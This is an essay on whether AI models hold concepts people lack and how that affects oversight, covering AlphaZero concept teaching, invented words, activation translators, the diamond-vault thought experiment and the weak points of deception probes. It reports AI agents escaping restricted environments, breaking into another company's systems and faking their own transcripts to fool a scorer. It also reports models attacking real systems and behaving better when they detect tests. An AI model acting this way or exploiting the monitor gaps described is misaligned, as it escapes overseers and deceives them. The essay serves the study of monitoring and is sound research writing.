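The first filter was teachability. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, which are other positions where the vector separates the preferred line from a weaker one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than one in five of these positions. It trained on some of the prototypes and was tested on others. In the reported examples, students learned much more from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. In some cases, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes improved a student as much as 10,000 or more steps of ordinary training. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

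The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and again from the same number of directions in human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it more accurately for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter, so fewer than one in fifty of the original candidates survived both.

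The novelty score compares the positions that arise in games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, and doesn't measure what the players were thinking. A grandmaster might understand an idea well but rarely use it, because human opponents avoid the positions where it applies. Testing whether the concepts were new to people therefore required seeing how well people did with them.

### Teaching four grandmasters

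Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and attempted new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
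|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. With only four puzzles per concept, failing to improve on one concept could easily be bad luck.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small for the counts, which show eight rises, three ties and two falls, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept is one observation, the standard error is at least 0.3. The gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven, but that would still be some evidence of improvement.

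It is harder to tell what the grandmasters learned, because the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other difficult puzzles. The student networks were compared with networks trained on random positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They think this is less likely because grandmasters search for hidden ideas all the time. They call the study a proof of concept and recommend a larger one.

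One puzzle shows what was unfamiliar. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, to g5, which tempted Black to attack it by advancing a pawn, and only then brought it back to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, so White could now give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six points together. White stands better after this exchange, but would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

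Players already knew about provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, but they lacked a sense of when these ideas belong together. Schut and colleagues suspect that this is typical, because people have strong habits about which ideas apply in which positions and AlphaZero puts less weight on the value of the pieces than people do. "Positions where this kind of plan works" is itself a way of grouping positions, and a player who can recognize new members of the group has learned something, even if AlphaZero could also be described as using our own concepts better. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

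Nobody can yet say exactly what the group has in common. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces, but admit that this may not capture the whole idea. They also found links between the new vector and the known chess concepts of gaining space and recapturing pieces. As with the soils sorted by feel, people can begin to learn the concept from examples before anyone can put it into words.

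The study is good evidence that a network can have useful concepts that the best human players lack, and some evidence that those players can learn them. It can't show that any concept is beyond people, because the teachability filter removed every concept that another network couldn't learn from examples. For the same reason, we can't use the remaining concepts to estimate what share of AlphaZero's concepts are alien. Both Wentworth and Olah could accept the result. Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that AI has no thoughts built from our concepts, doesn't fit AlphaZero, which encodes many human concepts.

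### Teaching a model a new word

Chess players can learn an unnamed concept from puzzles because each puzzle has a best move they can check. In most other subjects, people will need some way to talk about a model's concepts. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post on work at Google DeepMind, argues that existing human languages are inadequate for this because models form their concepts from trillions of words and many kinds of training. It proposes inventing new words.

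Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model. They added a made-up word to its vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding. Each training example had a question, the request "Give me a [new word] answer", and a response with some property, such as being one sentence long. Training made this response more likely than the model's usual one, so the word came to stand for the property.

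Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what the word meant. They had never given it a definition, but for a word trained on wrong answers it described responses with "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To check that such a description wasn't a lucky guess, they replaced the word in the request with the description and measured whether the model behaved the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

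They tried both single synonyms and longer descriptions. To write the descriptions, they asked the model twelve open questions and had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condense the answers into one instruction. The table shows how far each version moved the model from its normal behaviour (0%) towards the training examples (100%).

| Property of the answers | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
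|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

So for most of these properties, a description in English did nearly as well as the trained word. The exception was "use the word 'like' a lot". Anyone can understand that concept, yet the model's description of the trained word for it closed only 32% of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that part of even this improvement came from Gemini picking up on how often "like" appeared in the answers, and not from anything the model wrote about the word's meaning.

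### Synonyms that work only for machines

In an early experiment, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for the made-up word for one-sentence answers. Hewitt and colleagues took this for a mistake, but when they asked the model for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe shrank to a few words, such as "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers." The same request also shortened answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been given the made-up word. Their median length fell from 37 sentences to 4.

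Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models in the same way as the new word, though to people the meanings seem unrelated. For instance, asking for an "unrivaled" answer produced some flattery.

Some of the odd synonyms may reflect the embedding that training started from rather than what the model learned. For four of the seven properties, Hewitt and colleagues started from the embedding of "single". When they asked for synonyms of the word for frequent use of "like", the model gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", which seem to come from that starting word. None of them closed more than 5% of the gap. "Lack" is harder to dismiss because it changed the behaviour of a second model.

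The concept behind "lack" is familiar, since the answers are short and abrupt, and English has the word "terse" for that. The connection between the word and the concept is strange, so a machine-only synonym is closer to a coding difference than to a conceptual one. The example also shows that people can misread a model's description of itself even when the description is accurate, and that testing a description tells us more than judging whether it sounds right.

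One of the trained words came closer to a concept that people lack. It stood for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can state this definition but can't apply it, because nobody can reliably tell which of two sensible answers Gemini would favour. When Hewitt and colleagues gave Gemma five examples in the prompt, 28% of its answers had this property, compared with 67% when they used the trained word. Gemma could also combine this word with others, such as the one for short answers.

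Even here, the researchers chose the property and built the examples. The method shows that a model can attach a word to a pattern that people can't recognize by eye, but not that models form such patterns on their own. Researchers could next train words on patterns found inside a network, such as the AlphaZero vectors, and test whether the descriptions still work.

### How much survives translation

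Natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into words and back, don't require researchers to choose a concept beforehand. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used one copy of a language model to describe activations and a second to rebuild them from the descriptions. They first trained the copies on summaries of the text that had produced each activation, then trained the two together to reduce the reconstruction error.

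They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean vector).

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average vector, and 1 means it is perfect. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

The descriptions carry information about the model. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description indicated that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. The model then switched to a different rhyme about half the time, usually "mouse" or "house".

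The missing 20% to 40% may reflect the translator's limits rather than thinking that has no human equivalent. The score kept rising as the translator trained, by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps was multiplied by a given factor. The model under study didn't change during this training, so whatever later training recovered must have been translatable all along.

The descriptions also contain errors. For a passage about a royal dynasty, one might name a king whom the passage doesn't mention. The wrong name produces a wrong vector, but the mistake doesn't involve a concept that people lack. A short description may also leave out ordinary details, such as the exact wording of the text, because there are so many. The second copy may also fail to rebuild a vector from a good description.

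A high score wouldn't prove that people understand everything either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the reconstruction error doesn't require the description to be readable or related to what the vector represents. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which words like "lack" have meanings that no reader would suspect. The first stage of training and a penalty on drifting too far from it help keep the descriptions readable. One check is to paraphrase a description before rebuilding the vector, which keeps the ordinary meaning but would disrupt most private codes.

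The size of a shortfall is a poor guide to its importance, as with the remainder that a sparse autoencoder leaves. A shortfall would be more interesting if it stopped shrinking as translators improved, and if the missing part affected the model's behaviour.

### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured something narrower, namely which parts of a model's activations are ready to come out as words. They calculated how a small change at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 passages:

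J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Here h is the vector at the layer being studied, and h_final is the vector at the last layer. The table J converts a change in h into the expected change in h_final. The last layer has a direction for each token in the vocabulary, and combining these with J gives matching directions at earlier layers. The Jacobian lens checks for these matching directions. The J-space is the set of vectors made by adding a few of them together, usually no more than 25.

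These directions affect the model's answers. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the direction for "soccer" was active before it answered. When they replaced it with the direction for "rugby", the model answered rugby instead. Yet the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations, which might suggest that at least 90% of what happens inside the model can't be put into words.

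Their own results rule this reading out. They gave the model prompts of the form "Tell me about" followed by a concept's name, and recorded a vector of what was distinctive about its activations for each concept. Only 6–7% of the variance in these vectors lay in the J-space, even though every concept had an English name. If everything outside the J-space were alien, most of the model's representation of these named concepts would be alien too.

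When the model had to report a concept, its answer depended mostly on the part inside the J-space. In a larger version of the sports experiment, swapping that part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger part outside. The J-space therefore seems to separate what the model is ready to report from the rest of its processing, which is a different boundary from the one between human and alien concepts.

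A model can also use a familiar concept without that concept entering the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model gave an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear among the lens's top words while the model read the passage. When they asked which part of speech came next, "adjective" did appear. Both answers depended on the same piece of grammar, but the model had to name it only in the second.

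Pierucci and colleagues see the boundary of the J-space as a concrete way to ask how much of a model's organization has direct access to words. It can help with that question, but the basic lens has only one direction for each token, so it can miss even familiar concepts whose names take several tokens. A concept with no name would have no direction of its own. Most of its representation would probably lie outside the J-space, but so does most of the representation of every named concept.

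## Which difference threatens oversight

Suppose an inspector wants to know why a model rejected a job applicant. Judging the decision from the model's activations takes four steps. The inspector first locates the representation that made the difference, such as a direction in one layer. They then decode it, reading its value for this applicant without too much interference from other features. Next, they translate it by saying in words what it tracks. Finally, they judge whether that is an acceptable reason to reject someone.

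A coding difference makes information harder to locate and decode. Once the inspector has an accurate reading of the applicant's age, it needs no translation, and the law may already settle the judgement. Translation and judgement are harder when the difference is conceptual, because the inspector can read an unfamiliar feature exactly and still not know whether it is a stand-in for age, a fair measure of skill or neither.

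The division isn't perfectly clean, because a concept that nobody has labelled is also harder to locate with a probe.

### The diamond in the vault

The main reason to consider conceptual differences the deeper threat is that they would remain even if researchers could decode everything. The best-known version of this argument is a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI protects a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, receives camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions that lead to videos they would like.

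Most of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. People would approve the video. But if the predictor forecasts the video correctly because the camera will be showing a false picture, something in the predictor's computation must reflect the tampering.

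Christiano and colleagues would therefore like to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there. They add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as clumsy thefts in plain view, and they hope it will also answer correctly in harder cases.

For their analysis, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which, with probabilities attached. This assumption removes the coding problem, because anyone can look up the value of each variable in the predictor's net. The remaining problem is to match those variables to human ones, which they call ontology identification.

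Training could produce two very different reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor records what is at each position in space, for example, the direct translator finds the position that contains the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and videos to work out what a person who saw them would believe. If a thief has taken the diamond but the video still shows it in place, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

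People are never fooled in the training cases, so both reporters give the same answers and training does not favour the direct translator. It may even favour the human simulator. If people mislabelled ten of 10,000 training videos, a perfect human simulator would match all 10,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator would match only 9,990.

Christiano and colleagues look for ways to separate the two. One is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool the others, which gives better labels because that person knows what really happened. But a reporter could still do well by reasoning as thoroughly as possible in human terms, which would expose any trick a person could devise. It would fail only on tricks that rely on something people don't understand, such as an unknown way to corrupt a memory chip. AI assistants might teach people the missing science, but this could take far more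 computation than training the predictor did. People could also adopt whatever Bayes net predicts best, but that net might have no variable for "diamond".

Another approach is to penalize complexity, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. But the dictionary may grow as the predictor becomes larger and less like us, and the model of human reasoning stays the same size. With a large enough predictor, the human simulator could therefore be the simpler of the two, and the penalty would favour it.

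They also consider rewarding reporters that need only the early part of the predictor's computation, since the theft happens before the final video. This fails against a careful thief who first disables the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is disabled, a reporter can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, so it can give that answer before the predictor has computed whether the theft takes place.

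The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal from the center's contest on this problem. The proposal compares two worlds that look the same on camera, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so the proposal is to reward reporters whose answers differ. But a bad reporter could earn the reward by varying its answers with another hidden detail unrelated to the diamond.

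These arguments are about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they can think of a situation in which it fails, so their arguments don't show that real training would produce a human simulator. They also doubt that neat mismatches are likely, such as an AI that represents the world only as atoms. They worry more about messy mismatches, where no one would recognize the AI's concepts as abstractions at all, and in 2021 they thought language models might already do some of their computation with such concepts. The thought experiment does show that even with an accurate reading of every variable, overseers would still need to know which variables, in which combination, mean that the diamond is gone.

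### Where monitors fail now

Researchers can't yet read every variable. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Gemma 2 9B, an open model, to test whether sparse autoencoders help detect when a user intends harm. The harmful requests often included a jailbreak, text designed to stop the model from refusing. The researchers trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on about 3,900 from other datasets, with different jailbreaks. They also included harmless tasks that involve harmful text, such as repeating it in capitals.

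They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. An ordinary linear probe on the activations scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Detectors that used a single dictionary entry did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Those that used about 20 entries fitted it well but did worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

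The team offers several explanations, some about how the model encodes its concepts and others about which concepts it has. The dictionary may have missed the model's concept of harmful intent, or learned a distorted version of it. Or harmful intent may not be one of the model's basic concepts. In that case even a perfect dictionary would have no entry for it, and the probe would have succeeded by adding up many other concepts.

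Another result suggests that the problem lies in decoding. The researchers trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations. This probe could combine every entry in the dictionary, so if the only problem were that harmful intent is a mixture, it should have done as well as the probe on the original activations. Its AUROC on unfamiliar prompts was 0.048 lower, so the dictionary had lost some of the relevant information.

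Other teams reached similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that probes built on dictionaries don't consistently beat simpler methods, even in difficult conditions where they might be expected to help. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, a safety lab, in which linear probes also did better at detecting deception. The Google DeepMind team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems.

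A linear probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested whether probes could detect falsification in records of AI agents' work. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, and the researchers fed the records to a smaller open model and probed that model's activations. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification when the threshold allowed it to wrongly flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when the threshold allowed 1%.

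A company whose agents take a million neutral turns a day would get 20,000 false alarms a day at the looser threshold. If one person can review 200 alarms a day, the company would need 100 reviewers and would still miss more than two in five cases. With half as many reviewers, it would miss four in five.

Deception also comes in several kinds. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the best single probe for all of them raised a related score by only 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The larger gain came from an after-the-fact analysis in which the kind of deception was known. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organizations decide which kinds worry them and build a probe for each. They also note that existing probes sometimes flag honest answers.

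Differences in code between models may be easier to overcome. Activations differ in size and basis between model families, so a probe trained on one family can't be applied directly to another. *Rift* (2026) converts each model's activations into a form that doesn't depend on the basis, and reports that a probe trained on one family can then detect lies in another. The probes also transferred between two ways of getting a model to lie, and between languages. If this holds up, overseers may not have to start again with each new model.

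Decoding tools are also still improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, describe a version of the Jacobian lens that sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate table to each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. This version brings out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

### Why inspection is becoming more urgent

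On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team explained a change of direction similar to Google DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read a model's activations.

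People may soon learn less from what models write. Many current models reason in text before they answer, and monitoring this text is an easy way to oversee them. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

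Investigators have sometimes had only written records to work from. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that they relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions anyone reading the main model's activations. METR also could not query that model afterwards.

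That failure came before the question of alien concepts could arise, because as far as the reports show, nobody had tried to locate a representation. Henry attributes the failure partly to immature tools. It supports the view that coding, along with the cost and effort of dealing with it, is the more immediate threat.

### A probe with the wrong label

Suppose a company wants to know when its model deceives people. It collects 1,000 of the model's claims, has experts label each one honest or deceptive, and trains a probe to predict the labels from the model's activations. The probe agrees with the experts on 980 claims, so the company names the probe "deceptive claims" and starts using it.

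The direction it found actually tracks whether anyone will check the claim. In the training data, the model mostly made things up when nobody would check, so making things up and going unchecked almost coincided. Later the company uses the model for casual conversation, where it makes many honest claims that nobody checks, and for negotiations, where it misleads people who do check. The table shows the number of claims of each kind.

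| Kind of claim | Probe's reading | Training | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, nobody will check | Deceptive | 200 | 100 |
| Deceptive, somebody will check | Honest | 10 | 100 |
| Honest, nobody will check | Deceptive | 10 | 200 |
| Honest, somebody will check | Honest | 780 | 600 |

On the later claims, the probe is right about only 700 out of 1,000. It misses half of the 200 deceptive claims and flags a quarter of the 800 honest ones. The probe still decodes the model's feature perfectly, so improving the decoder would not fix these mistakes.

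Suppose a rival company sells a probe that does follow deception but suffers from interference. It misses 20% of deceptive claims in both settings and never flags an honest one. In training it misses 42 of the 210 deceptive claims and classifies 958 of the 1,000 claims correctly. Later it misses 40 of 200 and classifies 960 correctly.

| Probe | Correct in training | Correct later |
|---|---|---|
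| Wrong concept, perfect reading | 980 | 700 |
| Right concept, misses 20% | 958 | 960 |

A buyer who compared the two probes on the training cases would choose the wrong one. The noisy probe's errors are visible from the start, so the buyer can plan for them. If the probe missed each deceptive claim independently with probability 0.2, a model that made five such claims would escape notice about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵). The real rate would probably be higher, because the same interfering features would often be present and make the misses related.

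In real systems the contrast is less clean, because decoding errors can also grow in new settings. In the Google DeepMind experiment, probing the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the activations lowered the AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Interference depends on which features occur together, and new situations bring new combinations. But overseers don't need labels to measure how well a dictionary reconstructs new activations. This measurement gives them at least a partial warning of decoding errors, but no warning that a probe has the wrong label.

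Anyone can understand "claims nobody will check", so it isn't an alien concept, and the mistake is easy to fix once somebody thinks of it. The company could collect deceptive claims that people would check and honest claims that they wouldn't, and retrain the probe on them. If the model's feature were an alien concept, nobody would know which cases to collect.

In a very similar case, Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave language models a secret bit and had them tell the truth about it to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. On the ally trials, the true bit and the answer the model was supposed to give are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials could be tracking either.

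One version of Gemma 2 9B, trained by reward, lied to the rival on every trial in the evaluation. When Jayabahu used a probe trained only on ally trials to read the true bit on rival trials, its AUROC was 0.006, far worse than guessing. It ranked the rival trials almost exactly backwards, as a probe that tracked the required answer instead of the true bit would. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be read from them. The first probe's low score is therefore not evidence that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

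Testing on allies could not have revealed this. In another part of the study, Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama 3.1 8B that were both 100% accurate on new ally trials. On the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

Jayabahu could solve the problem because both possible meanings were familiar and the experimenter knew the secret bit. The probe trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples, which may explain part of its advantage. Since the prompt stated the bit, the probe may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. The study is still a warning about deception monitors, which developers often train in settings where a truthful answer is also the expected one.

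### If the human concept can still be computed

Perhaps it doesn't matter whether a model has alien concepts, as long as overseers can compute the human ones they care about from its activations. A predictor that records the material at each of a million positions has no variable for "the diamond is in the vault". But overseers could write a short program that checks whether any position inside the vault contains diamond, without learning to think as the predictor does.

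The Google DeepMind result supports this reply. If harmful intent isn't one of Gemma's basic concepts, a simple weighted sum of other things reproduced it almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar prompts. Christiano and colleagues are also sympathetic to it. They consider only plain questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and argue that answers to these may be enough to use an AI safely. Overseers who learned that the diamond would be gone could reject the plan without knowing how the theft worked.

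The reply assumes some overlap between the two ontologies. *core assumptions of elk*, a LessWrong post, points out that the vault problem allows the predictor to be arbitrarily alien but assumes that it "knows" about the diamond and that this knowledge is useful to it. According to the post, the problem would be unsolvable without that overlap. If Wentworth is right that the world leads different minds to the same concepts, the assumption is reasonable for diamonds. It is less obviously reasonable for a concept like deception, which depends on what people count as a misleading omission or a fair simplification.

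"Can be computed" is also too weak a condition. The activations in an early layer usually contain most of the input, so a sufficiently powerful program could work out from them anything a person could work out from the input. Such a program, a human simulator, would use its own reasoning and ignore whatever the model had discovered. The reply requires a program that draws on the model's knowledge, and the overseers need a way to tell when they have found one.

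People can read a new prompt and decide whether it is harmful, so Smith and colleagues could check that the probe for harmful intent still worked on new jailbreaks. In the vault, people can't label the cases that matter most, where the camera has fooled them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for honesty in general, which is hard to train when the questions are about things hidden from the person asking.

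So the reply works for human concepts that people can check independently in at least a representative sample of cases. Many safety questions involve such concepts, and for these an alien ontology would be only an inconvenience. For the others, the fact that a correct translation exists doesn't help overseers tell it from a plausible wrong one.

### Monitoring behaviour without translation

Overseers could also avoid the translation problem by watching what the model does, which doesn't require understanding its concepts. According to Henry, OpenAI says that the monitor it now uses on written reasoning would have alerted its security team to the Hugging Face break-in more than a day in advance. The monitor wasn't running at the time. In the near future, running simple monitors may prevent more harm than developing a better theory of concepts.

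But monitoring has limits that better monitors of the same kind won't remove. In the vault, the camera shows the same picture whether or not the diamond is there, so watching it more closely doesn't help. METR found that the agents in the OpenAI incident had similarly looked for ways to edit or fake their own transcripts, because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful fakes, all small, and METR couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

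Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly that they were being evaluated, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. Good behaviour in a test is then weak evidence of good behaviour in use. Inspecting a model's internals can help even when the model doesn't write down that it suspects a test. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoders to find cases in which the model apparently believed it was being evaluated but didn't write this, and they confirmed the findings by other methods.

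A compromise is to monitor activations without interpreting them. Suppose researchers locate a feature that nobody can interpret but that is usually active shortly before an agent deletes files it was told to keep. They could have the system pause the agent whenever the feature becomes active. This requires locating and decoding the feature but not understanding it.

Such an alarm is useful for known kinds of accident. It depends on a record of past deletions that people have recognized as bad, and it can't distinguish a change in what the feature does from a change in the agent's work. If the feature starts activating before harmless actions, the overseers will need some idea of what it tracks to decide well whether to ignore it.

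### Risks without a name

Both replies start from a list of things to look for, which Pierucci and colleagues argue may be incomplete. Developers test for behaviors such as deception, power seeking, self-preservation and flattery because people can describe these in advance and design situations that might provoke them. A model's actions may fit one of the descriptions even though a different distinction produced them.

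They imagine a representation that combines how closely people are watching, which tools are available, how uncertain the model is and how near the task is to completion. It needn't be a goal, and no word for a human motive would fit it. If it regularly affected what the model did, tests for familiar motives might find only part of the pattern. They therefore want researchers to designate such representations before trying to interpret them.

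Their main example comes from Anthropic's investigation of cases where Claude models attacked real computer systems. The developers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When the investigators made it clearer that the systems were real, the attacks didn't reliably stop, and Anthropic warned against inferring the model's beliefs from what it wrote.

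Pierucci and colleagues say this isn't evidence of an alien concept. The model may have written one thing while representing something equally familiar. The case shows that a readable explanation can be a poor guide to what caused an action.

People can also list harms more completely than they can list motives. Stolen money, damaged systems and injured people count as harm whatever the motive, so a missing category of motive matters only if people notice the harm too late to reverse it or never notice it. Both are serious risks with a system that acts quickly or knows more than the people monitoring it. For most present uses, monitoring outcomes would cover many of the gaps in the list of motives.

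The argument may be stronger for agents that developers train together. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which agents first learned to communicate in a human language and were then trained only on success at a shared task. The agents could still use each other's messages, but the messages drifted away from ordinary language. This training rewards distinctions that help the agents coordinate, whether or not people find them natural. Researchers could test whether the concepts behind the messages also drift, or only the code, by checking whether probes for familiar concepts still work on the agents' activations after training.

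### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Someone who mistakes a coding difference for a conceptual one may give up on monitoring a model too early. Single dictionary entries failed to detect harmful intent in Gemma, but a linear probe, one of the field's oldest and easiest tools to use, detected it from the same activations. A developer who stopped at the first result might have concluded that the model doesn't think about harm in any way we could follow, and would have gone without a monitor that works. The loss would be greater now than a few years ago, because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative and activations are the obvious alternative.

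This pessimism also affects what people fund and require. A regulator who believed networks were entirely alien would have no reason to ask developers to keep activations after an incident or let investigators query the model.

The opposite mistake is to assume that no other problem remains once the decoding problem is solved. The company in the invented example had a perfect reading, a sensible label and 98% agreement with its experts. It would have had good reason to relax its other checks, perhaps by letting the model negotiate without supervision, but the probe missed every deceptive claim in negotiations.

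Which mistake is worse depends on how far decoding has come. Monitors currently miss many cases for ordinary reasons, and nobody has shown that an alien concept caused a safety failure, so for most developers giving up too early is the more likely mistake. False confidence becomes the greater danger as the readings improve, because people will rely on them for more. It is also harder to notice than a missing monitor, since a monitor with the wrong label keeps producing readings that look normal.

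Coding errors and wrong labels also call for different precautions. Developers can guard against coding errors by using better decoders and testing them on new inputs. To guard against a wrong label, they have to look for cases where the feature would not match its label, and change the feature directly to see whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the label. In the invented example, the company could have strengthened the feature and watched what the model did. If the feature tracked deception, the model might have started to say false things. If it tracked whether anyone would check, the model might instead have left out its references, which would have given the company a reason to doubt its label.
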